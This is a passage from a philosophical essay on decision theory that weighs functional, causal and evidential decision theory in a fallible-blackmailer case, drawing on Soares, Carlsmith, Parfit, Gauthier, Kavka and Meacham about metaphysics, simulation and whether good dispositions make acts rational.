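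For a follower of EDT, taking the $100 would be a sign that a ray had struck, leaving her $900 worse off. So she takes the $1, and the description is true of her. Followers of CDT and FDT take the $100, so the description can't be true of them. Soares concludes that how an agent decides can determine which situations she can be in, and that a theory isn't at fault if its followers make a description of a bad situation inconsistent.

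The same reasoning applies to a blackmailer who never errs, since she never sends a demand to anyone who would refuse it. Soares sums this up as "forcing the contradiction never works, but it always would've worked". Nobody ever escapes her threat by refusing it, but she leaves some people alone because they would refuse. If this is right, a follower of FDT can't violate Guaranteed Payoffs when dealing with her, because they are never certain that they face a choice between −1 and −9.

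But Schwarz's answer, that his blackmailer can err, applies here too, and MacAskill's predictor also makes mistakes. A refuser who receives a demand from a 99% accurate blackmailer is in an unlikely but consistent situation. When he refuses, he shows that she misjudged him, and he loses 9.

One reader of MacAskill's essay proposed a more general version of Soares's slogan, on which decisions are for making bad outcomes *unlikely*. This version allows for mistakes, but it amounts to Demski's criterion. It supports a policy of refusing but gives no reason to doubt that this target has received a threat.

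A commenter on *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* suggested that the two sides interpret the problem differently. Most people assume that the situation in a thought experiment is real, while defenders of FDT and UDT leave open whether it ever occurs, since that may depend on the agent's policy. Another commenter replied that whatever is happening to an agent is real by definition. A defender of FDT can accept this when the blackmailer is fallible, because the threat the target has received is real whatever he does. But the defender then has to explain why the target should still give weight to the cases in which no threat arrives.

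### Whether the principle is neutral

The target who refuses and the critic who tells him to pay can agree on all the facts, including that the demand has arrived, that the blackmailer made a mistake and that the target will lose 9 by refusing. They disagree about whether he should compare his options only within the situation he observes. Guaranteed Payoffs requires him to do so whenever he is certain what that situation is. The principle is neutral between CDT and EDT, but it begs the question against FDT, whose defenders reject this requirement when they refuse to hold the threat fixed.

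That doesn't make Guaranteed Payoffs false, and it is easier to believe than CDT as a whole. But its support from both sides of the dispute over Newcomb's problem is less impressive than it looks, because it follows from a method that both sides share. CDT and EDT compare acts using only the probabilities that remain after an observation, and FDT rejects this method.

*A Trilemma Regarding Newcomblike Problems* argues that keeping such a principle also has a price. It sets a version of the principle beside two others:

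- **Statewise Dominance.** If one act is better than another in some states that the choice can't affect, and at least as good in all the rest, prefer it.
- **The Guarantee Principle.** Prefer a choice that leaves a better outcome certainly available to one that forces a worse outcome on you.

Given some standard assumptions about preference, no theory can satisfy all three. EDT violates Statewise Dominance because its followers take only one box in Newcomb's problem, although taking both is better whether the opaque box is full or empty. They would also pay almost $999,000 not to learn what a near-perfect predictor had put in the opaque box. If they learned, they would take both boxes, and a predictor who foresaw this would almost certainly have left them only $1,000.

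CDT violates the philosopher Jack Spencer's Guarantee Principle. In his example, an agent chooses among three boxes, and Box 3 always contains $40. If a predictor expects the agent to take Box 3, he puts $50 in each of the others. If he expects Box 1 or Box 2, he leaves that box empty and puts $100 in the other. Boxes 1 and 2 always contain $100 between them, so under CDT the better of the two is worth at least $50, and the agent takes it. The predictor has almost certainly foreseen her choice, in which case she gets nothing.

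Suppose she must first choose between a room containing $30 and a room containing the three boxes, and the predictor makes his prediction after she enters the second room. A follower of CDT expects to leave that room with nothing, so she takes the $30, although she could have walked in and picked up $40. A causal decision theorist can reply that she doesn't now control her later choice. The reply is consistent, but to accept it we must also accept a strange result for the sake of a theory, as FDT's defenders ask us to do in Bomb.

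An agent can reject Guaranteed Payoffs and still pay a blackmailer. On Gauthier's view, as the same essay describes it, an agent may abandon a commitment if keeping it would leave him worse off than never having made it. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, he would leave the $1,000, because he still gets the million if he keeps his commitment, but in Bomb he would pay the $100. By the same test, the sleeper should cut off his leg, since waking and losing it is better than never waking. The blackmail target should pay, because he loses 9 by refusing and would have lost at most 1 without a commitment to refuse.

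## What would make an unmade threat relevant now

A target who follows FDT refuses to pay because of situations in which nobody threatens him, even though he knows he has been threatened. He needs to explain why those situations should still affect his decision.

*Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, a 2026 post on the online forum LessWrong, argues that every such explanation depends on a claim in metaphysics, the branch of philosophy that studies what exists and what depends on what. In its main example, a near-perfect predictor called Omega demands $100 to keep an embarrassing fact secret. Making a threat leaves Omega slightly worse off, so he makes one only when he predicts payment. The author then supposes that the victim is a newly created AI, and that Omega threatens it before it can modify itself or commit to anything.

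This victim is newly created, so it had no chance to prepare, and its reasons for refusing can't come from anything it did or promised earlier. The author agrees that refusers seem to do better, and that an agent should turn itself into a refuser beforehand if it can. But neither point clearly settles what a new agent should do about a threat it has already received. Omega may have predicted the agent's choice by studying its program before anyone ran it, but the agent took no part in writing that program.

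The post considers three explanations. Other branches of reality may exist, and refusing protects the agent there. Refusing may settle what happened in the past, or make the present situation impossible. Or the agent may really be an abstract computation whose output affects events in the physical world. The author thinks something like this is true, but objects that FDT's defenders seldom say which of these they accept.

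### Other branches of reality

Suppose reality has 100 branches of equal weight, each containing a version of the target, and the blackmailer predicts correctly in 99 of them. If the target's decision procedure pays, she threatens 99 versions of him, and they lose 99 in total. If it refuses, she threatens only one, who loses 9. A target who cares equally about every version of himself would want the procedure to refuse, even if he is the one who loses 9.

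Wei Dai made an assumption of this kind when he first presented UDT. He recalled in a comment on *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* that he had described the decision maker as a program that cares about what happens in other programs or mathematical structures. He had also cited the physicist Max Tegmark's idea that all mathematical structures exist physically. The post attributes a similar view to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher.

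Dai also allowed that people might have preferences about these structures even if the structures don't physically exist. The post's author dismisses this as a formal trick, arguing that nobody cares about things they don't believe, on a gut level, are real. People do care about characters in novels, though probably not enough to accept ruin for them. A bigger problem is that such a preference, like the proud man's love of defiance, would change the case, and we would learn nothing about a target with ordinary preferences.

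Even if the branches exist, a causal decision theorist can object that they don't influence one another. The blackmailer in another branch has studied the version of the target who lives there and has already decided whether to write to him. Nothing the target does here affects her decision, so under CDT it stays fixed while he compares paying with refusing. To count his refusal as protecting his counterparts in other branches, he must already accept that he should choose as if fixing the output of a procedure they all share.

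One commenter on the post noticed a related problem with the idea that refusing stops threats in other branches. Each branch either has no threat to stop or has one that it is too late to stop. The commenter preferred to say that refusing makes the branches without a threat exist more and the others exist less, but it is hard to see what "existing more" means. If it means that a branch was more probable before the blackmailer acted, the claim is only that refusers receive fewer threats, which the causal decision theorist already accepts. If it means anything else, the commenter would have to explain how a choice can affect it.

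The branches also don't remove the need for impossible suppositions. Dai pointed out that if all possible worlds exist, it makes sense to keep giving weight to those one doesn't observe, but it seems to make no sense to think that impossible worlds exist too. He and others discussed a predictor who asks for money because the twentieth digit of pi is even, and who would have rewarded people willing to pay if it had been odd. No possible world has a different digit there, so no version of the payer collects the reward. The output of the target's decision procedure is also a mathematical fact. If the procedure refuses, it refuses in every branch that contains it, so the 99 versions who pay don't exist.

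### Settling the past

If refusing to pay could settle past events, an unmade threat could be relevant even if there were only one world. In his 2021 essay *Can you control the past?*, Joe Carlsmith argues that people can "control" events they have no causal contact with, including past ones. His main example is a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of a deterministic program that receive exactly the same inputs. Whatever one copy writes on its whiteboard, the other writes too, even if it is light-years away. Carlsmith calls this kind of control extremely weird but believes it is possible.

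A causal decision theorist would say that each copy only learns what the other is doing. But someone can find the example convincing and still pay the blackmailer, because the target has seen the letter, while neither copy has seen what the other chose. Followers of EDT, for instance, cooperate with their copies and also pay the blackmailer.

A defender of FDT needs a bolder claim to explain why refusing matters after the letter has arrived. Soares makes one in *Notes on "Can you control the past"*, a set of comments on the essay that includes Carlsmith's replies. He denies that followers of theories like FDT ever turn down a guaranteed payoff. His example is the hitchhiker who has reached town. Critics say this man would certainly be better off keeping the driver's money. Soares answers that the case they imagine is impossible, because a driver who predicts accurately never brings a man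 to town who will keep the money. If this man kept it, he would have died in the desert. By the same reasoning, if the target refused a blackmailer who predicts accurately, he would never have received a letter and would lose nothing.

Carlsmith replied that a critic might then call the view "flat out metaphysically wrong". He thought this could be a worse fault than violating Guaranteed Payoffs, since it is worse to say false things about what an act leads to than strange things about what is rational. Soares agreed that this would be a valid objection to his position, unlike the complaint about Guaranteed Payoffs. He makes the same charge against CDT, which he thinks treats contradictions as possible outcomes.

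Soares gives the example of being offered a cookie or a bonk on the head and told that you will choose the bonk. As in his cosmic-ray example, one of the choices makes the description false. But if someone actually made you this offer, you could take the cookie, and she would have been wrong. The result is puzzling only if the person making the prediction can't be wrong, and the blackmailer can be wrong.

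Soares argues that this difference doesn't matter. He divides a problem into the case where the predictor reasons accurately and the case where she does not. He claims that CDT, EDT and FDT all combine such cases in the same way, and that they agree about what to do if she reasons badly. So any disagreement must be about the accurate case, in which refusing after a threat is a contradiction. He calls this a theorem, though he has not carefully checked the proof.

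Suppose a blackmailer is right 99% of the time because she reasons accurately 98% of the time and otherwise tosses a coin.

| Output of the target's procedure | She reasons accurately (98%) | She tosses a coin (2%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | −1 | −0.5 | −0.99 |
| Refuse | 0 | −4.5 | −0.09 |

These are the same averages FDT gives in the running case. But Carlsmith wondered whether the hitchhiker could accept the division into cases and still keep the money. He is already in town, so if he keeps it, he must be in the case where the driver reasoned badly, and everyone agrees he should keep it in that case. The blackmail target can reason similarly. He already has a letter, so if he refuses, the blackmailer has misjudged him and he loses 9. Soares answered that this reasoning wrongly treats the predictor's accuracy as something the agent controls.

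But "accuracy" can mean either that a prediction turns out correct or that it was sensitive to the choice. Carlsmith had suggested that sensitivity is what matters, and Soares agreed. The target does control whether the prediction turns out correct, just as you make a friend wrong if she predicts that you will order tea and you order coffee. He can't control how the blackmailer assessed him, because she has already done it. A causal decision theorist can hold both her method and her letter fixed and conclude that if he refused, a generally reliable method would have failed this time.

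Soares also argues that an agent's behaviour should not change enormously when near certainty replaces certainty, so someone who would refuse a perfect blackmailer should also refuse an almost perfect one. This gives a follower of CDT no reason to refuse, since she pays at every level of accuracy. She can even use the same principle to argue that, since one should pay an almost perfect blackmailer, one should also pay a perfect one if a demand ever arrived.

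### Being the algorithm

FDT's graphs suggest another way to make sense of refusing. In these graphs, the blackmailer's prediction and the target's physical act both depend on the output of the target's decision function. It is unclear how the target could set that output if he is a human body, because the output then seems to lie outside him. But if he is the function, he sets the output by deciding.

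*Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* quotes Scott Garrabrant, who has worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describing Yudkowsky and Soares's paper as an attempt to get decision theorists to identify with their algorithms instead of with physical objects. According to the post, the same idea appears in the paper, where an agent who sees that the transparent box is full considers taking both boxes. She reasons that if her procedure gave that answer, the box would probably be empty and her brain would not be running the procedure, because nobody would have shown her a full box. Christiano has described a more radical uncertainty about whether he is thinking about worlds that don't exist, or whether we don't exist and some real world is thinking about us.

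Soares has a less extravagant version. He thinks that if two people are physically identical and observe the same things, no further fact makes one of them you. But a predictor rarely needs to reproduce a whole person. He imagines Omega's little sister, Omicron, who can't foresee what picture you would draw but can foresee whether you would take one box. Her reasoning contains only the small part of you that deals with simple decision problems. Soares therefore says that he, as a whole person, can't control the past, but that his decision algorithm controls what comes after each place where it runs, which may include a predictor's head. Carlsmith answered that this would still feel magical to him, because he identifies with the whole person, though he suspected that they were partly debating how best to use the word "you".

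A causal decision theorist can accept this account of Omicron and still ask why the threatened person should care how well his algorithm does elsewhere, since he is the one exposure would ruin. A more specific problem is that the blackmailer wrote to him because she concluded that he would pay. If he refuses, he has reached the opposite conclusion, so either she was not running his algorithm or she made a mistake in running it. The explanation relies on the two of them carrying out the same computation, but whenever someone refuses a real threat, they have not done so.

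A defender might reply that the algorithm should decide without assuming that any real person has received a letter, since it may be running only in the blackmailer's head. The post's author thinks this requires too much doubt. To refuse to pay as FDT recommends, the target would have to go further than Descartes, who doubted whether his senses were accurate, and doubt whether he is having any experiences at all. He has excellent evidence that he is having them, and giving that evidence any weight would make him more willing to pay than FDT allows.

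A commenter on *Can you control the past?* describes an example with this structure. Rooms numbered 1 to 5 may each contain a copy of the same person, who writes a number on a blackboard. All the copies write the same number, and a room is occupied only if that number is within 1 of the room's own. If they write 3, rooms 2, 3 and 4 are occupied, and if they write 7, all the rooms are empty. But a person holding the chalk knows that at least one room is occupied, and it is hard to believe she could change this by writing 7.

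### Being the blackmailer's simulation

A threatened person can more easily doubt that they are the real target if the blackmailer predicts people by simulating them. In the defence of FDT that a reader sent to Schwarz in 2020, the LessWrong user dxu argued that the story leaves open whether the threatened person is real or a hypothetical version of the real one, and that the person's own decision settles which. According to dxu, someone who pays is almost certainly real, while someone who refuses is very likely hypothetical. Schwarz replied that he was sure that he was the real version of himself and that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical.

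That is a good reply if a hypothetical person doesn't exist. But a detailed simulation does exist, and might have the same evidence and thoughts as the person it copies. Suppose the blackmailer runs one simulation of the target receiving her letter, and writes to the real target only if the simulated one pays. The target can't tell which one he is, and he cares only about what happens to the real one. Let s be his credence, or degree of belief, that he is the simulation. CDT can then recommend refusing, because a refusal in the simulation causes the blackmailer not to write.

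The running payoffs can illustrate how large s has to be. If he is real, paying is worth −1 and refusing −9. If he is the simulation, refusing is worth 0, because the real target then never gets a letter, and the value of paying depends on what the real target will do when the letter arrives.

| What he expects the real target to do | Value of paying | Value of refusing | He refuses if |
|---|---|---|---|
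| Pay | −1 | −9(1 − s) | s is more than 8/9 |
| Refuse | −1 − 8s | −9(1 − s) | s is more than 8/17 |

If he expects the real target to pay, he must be more than 89% confident that he is the simulation before he refuses. The threshold drops to about 47% if he expects the real target to refuse, because paying in the simulation would then lead to a real threat, a refusal and a loss of 9.

At a credence of one half, CDT's advice therefore depends on what the target expects to do. The two versions reason alike, so if he is confident that he will pay, he expects the other version to pay too, which makes paying the better choice. If he is confident that he will refuse, refusing is better for the same reason. CDT alone doesn't settle which expectation a newly created AI with no record of past decisions should start from.

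A credence of one half is also natural only for someone who expects to pay, because both the real and simulated versions of that person see a letter. The real version of a reliable refuser almost never sees one, so a refuser who sees a letter should be nearly certain that he is the simulation. Dxu's claim is right to that extent. But under CDT, refusing does not make him a simulation, and his expectation that he will refuse is only evidence about which version he already is.

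This reasoning depends on the simulated target caring about the real one. If the simulation cares only about itself, and the blackmailer will switch it off whatever it does, it gains nothing by refusing. A selfish target should therefore consider only the possibility that he is real, and pay.

Additional simulations don't necessarily help. Suppose the blackmailer runs nine and predicts that the target will do what most of them do. A target who expects all nine to pay might be 90% confident that he is one of them. But under CDT he holds the choices of the other eight fixed, so his refusal would not change her prediction, and he should pay.

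The reasoning fails altogether if the blackmailer doesn't simulate anyone. If she judges people by their past conduct or their facial expressions, she creates nobody who might wonder whether he is real. The author of *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* sets simulations aside because FDT is also supposed to apply to crude predictors, such as one who is right only 60% of the time. (If such a predictor demanded $100, FDT would recommend refusing only if exposure cost less than $150.)

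A commenter answered that even if you can tell that you are not inside a crude prediction, the simple algorithm you share with it can't distinguish the two cases. But you decide as a whole person, and you have no obvious reason to ignore what you know. If the simulation is good enough to leave you in real doubt about whether you are in it, you have a reason to refuse, but causal decision theory already accounts for that reason.

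### Evaluating policies without other worlds

Several commenters on the post denied that FDT needs any unusual metaphysics. One compared it with probability theory, in which someone can give each face of a die a one in six chance without believing that reality has six branches. Followers of CDT also consider acts that never happen, even if the past and the laws of nature together rule them out. Gallow (2022) examines that puzzle in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, but nobody concludes from it that the acts must exist somewhere. The commenter thinks FDT likewise uses situations without a threat as part of a model for choosing a policy.

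The post's author replies that the two theories consider different kinds of unreal situation. A follower of CDT considers a refusal that would actually happen if he chose it, while a follower of FDT considers making his own situation impossible. The author grants that even probabilities are slightly metaphysical, but thinks FDT is perhaps a hundred times more so. The difference is real, but it need not be about what exists, because a target can compare policies by the results he could have expected from them before the letter came, while still believing that he has received it.

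Separating belief from choice in this way also addresses a worry a reader raised under Schwarz's post in May 2020. The reader imagined an agent that watches a camera and records a gigabyte of random noise. Ordinarily the agent would discard any hypothesis that mispredicted the noise. But it might also consider a hypothesis on which its own FDT calculation determines each bit of the recording. No observation would count against that hypothesis, so the agent would eventually believe it. An agent avoids this if it learns from its observations in the ordinary way and disregards them only when comparing policies.

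The comparison with probability still doesn't give the target a reason to refuse. Someone betting on a die considers all six faces because she doesn't know which will come up. Once she sees a four, she stops giving weight to the others. The target has seen the letter, but under FDT he still gives weight to the possibility that it never came. Probability theory can represent that possibility, but it gives him no reason to act on it after the evidence has ruled it out.

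Another commenter suggested that a person with ordinary beliefs about what exists could count an act as good if it belongs to the strategy that wins most. The post's author asked in what sense refusing is the winning strategy for an AI that Omega threatens as soon as it is created, since refusing will leave it worse off. The commenter answered that refusing wins in a model where the AI varies its strategy and works out the results. Such an AI would not have to call the unmade threat real, because it would use that word only for things it expects to see or can interact with. When it considers a different strategy, it is representing the reasoning of Omega, who does exist.

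On this account, the unmade threat represents the fact that Omega would not have threatened an AI that would refuse to pay. A causal decision theorist accepts this fact but denies that it is relevant to what the AI should do now. A more detailed model of Omega would not settle the disagreement.

One commenter argued that people already accept similar reasoning in poker. A player's equilibrium strategy may be to fold with a certain probability, even in a single game against an opponent she will never meet again. The commenter thought that if she used dice to decide, raising could have the higher expected value even when the roll meant she should fold, and that folding would then be like refusing blackmail. But in equilibrium, a player randomises between two moves only when they have the same expected value against her opponent's strategy. She therefore loses nothing on average by folding,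 whereas the target loses 8 by refusing.

Another comment pointed out that people meet these problems as hypothetical questions, so the only real effect of their answer is to reveal how they would behave. This gives them a causal reason to say they would refuse, but it doesn't help an agent whom Omega has actually threatened.

A defender of FDT could instead adopt, as a basic principle, that agents should follow whichever policy was best before the threat. This principle is compatible with any view about what exists. But she would still have to explain why the newly created AI should follow a policy it never adopted and that has already failed to prevent the threat.

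## Whether a good disposition makes the act rational

An older philosophical debate deals with people who did adopt the policy they are later supposed to follow. Everyone in it agrees that a target who can still influence the blackmailer's assessment should become someone who refuses. Refusers do better by 0.9 on average if she is 99% accurate, so even a follower of CDT would give up as much as that beforehand to become one. The disagreement is about a further claim:

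*If it is rational to acquire a disposition, it is rational to act on it.*

If this is true, a defender of FDT doesn't need to appeal to other worlds or to control over the past. She can start from the causal decision theorists' belief that it is rational to become a refuser, and infer that it is rational for a refuser to refuse when a threat arrives.

### Agents who bind themselves

Some ways of becoming a refuser leave the target no choice about whether to pay later. Suppose he locks his money in a trust that he can't open for a year. If a threat arrives during that year, he can't pay, so his failure to pay isn't irrational.

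Schwarz discusses commitments like this in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, a post about teaching the problem to undergraduates. Many of the students who favoured one box would take only one even if both were transparent, reasoning that committing to one box makes the predictor likely to supply the million. Schwarz agrees that anyone who knows about the problem before the prediction should commit to one box if he can. By this he means what Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne called "binding" in 2004, which is turning one's future self into an automaton that carries out the plan without consulting its information or goals. Schwarz has some sympathy for the three philosophers' view that ideally rational agents need this capacity. He thinks such an agent might end up taking one box but could not rationally *decide* to take it.

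A causal decision theorist can say the same about a target who has bound himself to refuse. The disputed claim matters when the target could still pay but his character or convictions lead him to refuse.

### Parfit's threat-ignorer

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, denies that a good disposition makes the act rational. He was defending the Self-interest Theory, which gives each person the single aim that his life go as well as possible for him. Someone with this aim may do better if he sometimes acts against it. Kate, a writer in one of Parfit's examples, wants above all to write good books, so she often works until she is exhausted and depressed. Her life would be duller and worse without this desire, so she thinks it would be irrational to lose it, but she also thinks it is irrational to overwork.

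In a more dramatic example, a robber threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless the man opens his safe. The man expects the robber to kill him and the children even if he gets the gold inside, because they could describe his car to the police. So he swallows a drug that makes him briefly insane. When the robber tortures him, he says it is agony and asks for more. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber can only flee. It was rational to take the drug, but Parfit holds that the man's behaviour under its influence is still irrational. He calls this "rational irrationality".

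The philosopher David Gauthier, who had defended the disputed claim, replied that the man's crazy behaviour helps to convince the robber and is therefore rational on any view. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001), Parfit changes the example to answer him. The robber now sees the man take the drug and knows what it does, so nothing the man does afterwards affects the robber. While drugged, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. If a useful disposition made every act that results from it rational, burning the manuscripts would be rational.

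That refutes the claim as it stands, but a defender could restrict it to the acts that make the disposition useful. Burning manuscripts is a side effect of the drug, whereas a refuser escapes blackmail because he would refuse.

Another of Parfit's examples is harder to escape in this way. Two men share a desert island, and neither can deceive the other. One becomes a "threat-fulfiller", who always carries out his threats even when this is worse for him. He has a bomb that could destroy the island, and he makes the other man his slave by threatening to set it off. The slave can free himself by becoming a "threat-ignorer", who ignores threats whatever the cost, because his master would see the change and know that another threat would only get them both killed. So the slave makes himself believe that it is always rational to ignore threats, and he is freed. One day the master forgets this and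 demands a coconut under the usual threat. The former slave refuses, knowing that the master will set off the bomb, and both men die.

Parfit thinks it was rational for the man to become a threat-ignorer but irrational for him to refuse the coconut, since refusing was disastrous for him and better for no one. The example has the same structure as the blackmail case, with the master's lapse of memory in place of the blackmailer's wrong prediction. But it will persuade only people who share Parfit's judgment. A follower of FDT would say that the man was right to refuse and had bad luck, as she says of a refuser who receives a blackmailer's letter.

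Parfit also argues that being better off for believing something is not evidence that it is true. If the Self-interest Theory is true, it is irrational to ignore a threat at the cost of one's life, so the man's new belief is false. If the theory is false, its advice to acquire the belief doesn't support the belief. Parfit credits Shelly Kagan with this objection to Gauthier. He adds that a demon might reward people for believing that nobody can act rationally unless he is called Bertie and wears a pink bow tie. Similarly, a target who would be safer if he believed FDT has a reason to try to believe it, but that reason isn't evidence that FDT is correct.

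### Deterrence and the toxin

Governments faced the same question about nuclear weapons during the Cold War. Frederick Kroon's *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality* traces it to strategists of the 1950s, who held that a full nuclear exchange would be suicidal and therefore irrational, but that seriously threatening one could be entirely rational.

Gregory Kavka turned this into a set of moral paradoxes in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978). Suppose a nation can prevent a terrible attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate against innocent people. Forming the intention may be right because it will probably prevent the attack, even though carrying it out would be wrong. In *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, Kavka writes that retaliation would punish the leaders who attacked and stop them dominating the postwar world, but it would kill many millions of civilians and might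 even destroy the human race. David Lewis noted in *Devil's Bargains* that forming the intention may be wrong simply because it is too risky or unlikely to work, in which case there is no paradox.

Kavka thinks it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out, so he rejects the moral version of the disputed claim. But he also thinks that a rational and good agent cannot form such an intention without first corrupting himself.

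Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983) poses the problem without the morality or the war. A billionaire shows you a toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. You don't have to drink it to get the money. By tomorrow afternoon the payment will be settled, so drinking would gain you nothing and make you ill for a day. Because you know this now, you can't sincerely intend to drink it.

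A follower of CDT who wants to become a refuser has the same difficulty. Resolving to refuse isn't enough, because he knows he will have reason to pay if a threat comes. He needs a trust fund, a drug or a new set of values. A follower of FDT needs none of these, because she thinks refusing will be rational when the time comes. This is a practical advantage, and Gauthier based his case on a similar one.

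### Gauthier's defence

In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier imagines a farmer who has crops to harvest next week and a neighbour who has crops to harvest a week later. Both would do better by harvesting together, but the neighbour will help first only if she expects help in return. The farmer doesn't care about her, and he is about to retire to Florida, where his reputation at home won't matter. If he always chooses the act with the best consequences from that moment on, he knows that he won't return her help. He therefore can't sincerely assure her that he will, and he is a bad liar, so he harvests alone.

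Gauthier concludes that the farmer is deliberating badly. His argument has three premises:

1. The farmer's aim is that his life go as well as possible.
2. A way of deliberating is rational if using it serves this aim best, counting the acts it makes possible as well as the acts it leads to.
3. An act is rational if a rational way of deliberating supports it.

A farmer who keeps his assurances can give them sincerely, so he gets help with his crops. The second premise implies that his way of deliberating is rational, and the third implies that it is rational for him to help his neighbour.

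By the same reasoning, Gauthier would drink the toxin. He thinks it is "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink". He points out that a miserable night strapped to a couch, with a tube in your mouth to deliver the toxin on schedule, would be worth it if it convinced the billionaire. Deciding to drink earns the same million without that night. People who call drinking mad must therefore regard their own rationality as an obstacle to get around.

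The weak point is the third premise. Lewis had already objected to an earlier version of Gauthier's argument, which was about nuclear deterrence. He agreed that it could be rational to intend to retaliate but denied that retaliation would be rational. Gauthier replied that nobody can consistently accept a policy while rejecting the actions it requires. Parfit answers that the policy doesn't require the actions. The disposition to retaliate deters an attacker, and the retaliation itself achieves nothing. Likewise, a blackmailer leaves a refuser alone because he is disposed to refuse. If she misjudges him and threatens him anyway, his refusal doesn't protect him from anything.

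Stephen Darwall argues that what first leads Gauthier towards maximising utility threatens to undermine his attack on it. In the toxin case, for example, a man who forms the intention to drink the toxin because he wants his life to go well must make his life go worse the following afternoon by drinking it.

### Gauthier's change of mind about threats

In 1986, Gauthier accepted that the islander should refuse the coconut, writing "We are unmoved." In *Assure and Threaten*, he withdrew his defence of carrying out failed threats and adopted the test that keeping a commitment must leave you better off than never having made it. By this test, an agent should pay the $100 in Bomb. Duncan MacIntosh, summarizing Gauthier's premises, adds that you therefore can't rationally form an intention if you expect that carrying it out would leave you worse off than never having formed it.

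The change matters because you have to honour an assurance when it succeeds, by returning the help the other person has given you, but you have to carry out a threat only when it fails and the other person refuses to give way. So someone who has to honour an assurance has usually benefited from giving it, while someone who has to carry out a threat has gained nothing by making it.

In Gauthier's example, two farmers maintain a lane together. One plans to stop contributing, and the other threatens to let the lane decay if she does. If she stops anyway, carrying out the threat leaves him with a ruined lane, whereas without the threat he would have had a good lane that he maintained alone. Under the new test, he should maintain the lane rather than carry out the threat.

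Like the threat, a disposition to refuse blackmail succeeds when nobody has to act on it. Its benefit is that no letter comes, so a target who receives one and has to refuse has gained nothing from the disposition. In the table, the neighbour, the billionaire and the blackmailer are all assumed to predict well enough for FDT to take their predictions into account.

| Case | What the agent has gained by the time he must act | Gauthier (1994) | FDT | CDT |
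|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | Help with his crops | Help | Help | Don't help |
| Toxin | $1,000,000 | Drink | Drink | Don't drink |
| Blackmail | Nothing | Pay | Refuse | Pay |

Someone can therefore reject CDT's advice about assurances and intentions and still think the blackmail target should pay. A defender of FDT can't rely on the appeal of keeping one's word, because people who keep their word usually end up better off than if they had never given it.

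### Policies that have paid off before

Gauthier also applied his test to policies. A firm with a policy of retaliating against every competitor who cuts prices may lose from a particular retaliation and still be better off than if it had never had the policy. In that case, he says, it is rational to retaliate. He suggests that the rational response to people who make threats may likewise be a policy of resisting them.

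Suppose ten blackmailers assess the target in turn, each of them 99% accurate. The first nine leave him alone because they correctly judge that he would refuse, but the tenth misjudges him and sends a demand. A payer could have expected to lose 0.99 to each of the nine and would then lose 1 to the tenth, or 9.91 in total. The refuser loses only 9 by refusing the tenth. His policy has left him better off even after this loss, so by Gauthier's test he should refuse. If only eight blackmailers had passed him over, a payer would have lost 8.92, and the refuser should pay. (Gauthier also counts benefits that the policy may still bring, which would lower the number.)

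Gauthier excludes what he calls apocalyptic threats, where the loss from failure would exceed anything the whole policy could ever gain. Schwarz's case, in which a blackmailer demands $1 and threatens ruin, should be excluded too. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, the target would need to have escaped about a million such demands before refusing one was rational.

Parfit objects to counting past benefits at all. He supposes that becoming a threat-ignorer once saved the islander's life, and that a rescue party has just landed on the beach. The islander will soon be free if he hands over the coconut, but will die if he refuses. The disposition has benefited him overall, but Parfit asks why he should die now merely because it saved him in the past. Gauthier must agree that it would be rational for the man to lose the disposition if he could, and it is hard to see why it should still be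 rational to act on it.

A blackmail target who has escaped blackmail nine times is in the same position. He keeps the benefit of those escapes whether or not he pays the tenth blackmailer, so they give him no reason to refuse and lose 9 when he could pay and lose 1.

Parfit suggests that Gauthier should instead say that acting on a disposition is rational only while having it still makes one's life go better. The islander could then rationally hand over the coconut, and the target could rationally pay. But someone who could break a promise quickly and in secret would also do better to lose his trustworthiness for a few minutes, so the revised rule would let him break it. Gauthier wanted above all to show that keeping such promises is rational.

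### Resolute choice and Meacham's rule

Edward McClennen reached a view like Gauthier's early one by thinking about plans. In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), he contrasts a sophisticated chooser with a resolute one. A sophisticated chooser foresees that he will abandon a plan when the time comes, so he either picks another plan or gives something up to bind himself. A resolute chooser adopts the best plan and carries it out because he adopted it. Unlike Schwarz's automaton, the resolute chooser still makes a choice at the end.

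The main argument for being resolute is that it saves the target the cost of binding himself. Suppose that, before the blackmailer assesses him, he can lock away his money at a cost of 0.5. A sophisticated target pays for the lock and expects to lose 0.59 in total, while a resolute target plans to refuse without the lock and expects to lose 0.09. The resolute target does better, though both start with the same preferences and options.

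Defenders of resolute choice add, as Demski does about his gambler, that the target knew the odds when he made his plan. A reply in Gauthier's retraction is that even someone who foresaw that his threat might fail made it because he believed this was his best course. Once the threat has failed, he knows that it did not work, and he disregards that knowledge if he carries it out. The target who planned to refuse has likewise learned that his plan did not keep the blackmailer away. The resolute chooser can answer only that the plan already allowed for this possibility.

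Resolute choice also requires the agent to have actually made a plan. In 2010, Christopher Meacham proposed a rule without that requirement, which says you should do what you *would* have bound yourself to do. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne had described agents whom standard decision theory leads to disaster unless they can bind themselves, and had argued that the theory isn't to blame when they can't. Meacham thinks we should reject that defense. On his "cohesive" theory, an agent chooses as if following a strategy that looked best by her initial beliefs, before she had any evidence.

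Under Meacham's rule, the target should refuse if he would have bound himself to refuse, whether or not he ever thought about blackmail. The rule has the same counterexamples as FDT. In Bomb, the agent would have bound himself to take the left-hand box, so the rule implies that it is rational for him to take it and burn to death.

Meacham's rule must also specify when the imaginary binding takes place. An adult human would have had years to bind himself before any blackmailer noticed him, but Omega assessed the newly created AI by studying its program before anyone ran it. If the AI imagines binding itself in its first moment, it is too late to influence Omega, so by a causal calculation it should bind itself to pay. If it imagines binding itself before Omega looked, it must imagine acting before it existed. Using initial beliefs settles what the AI should believe when it binds itself, but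 not whether the binding could influence Omega.

### Judging the disposition and the act separately

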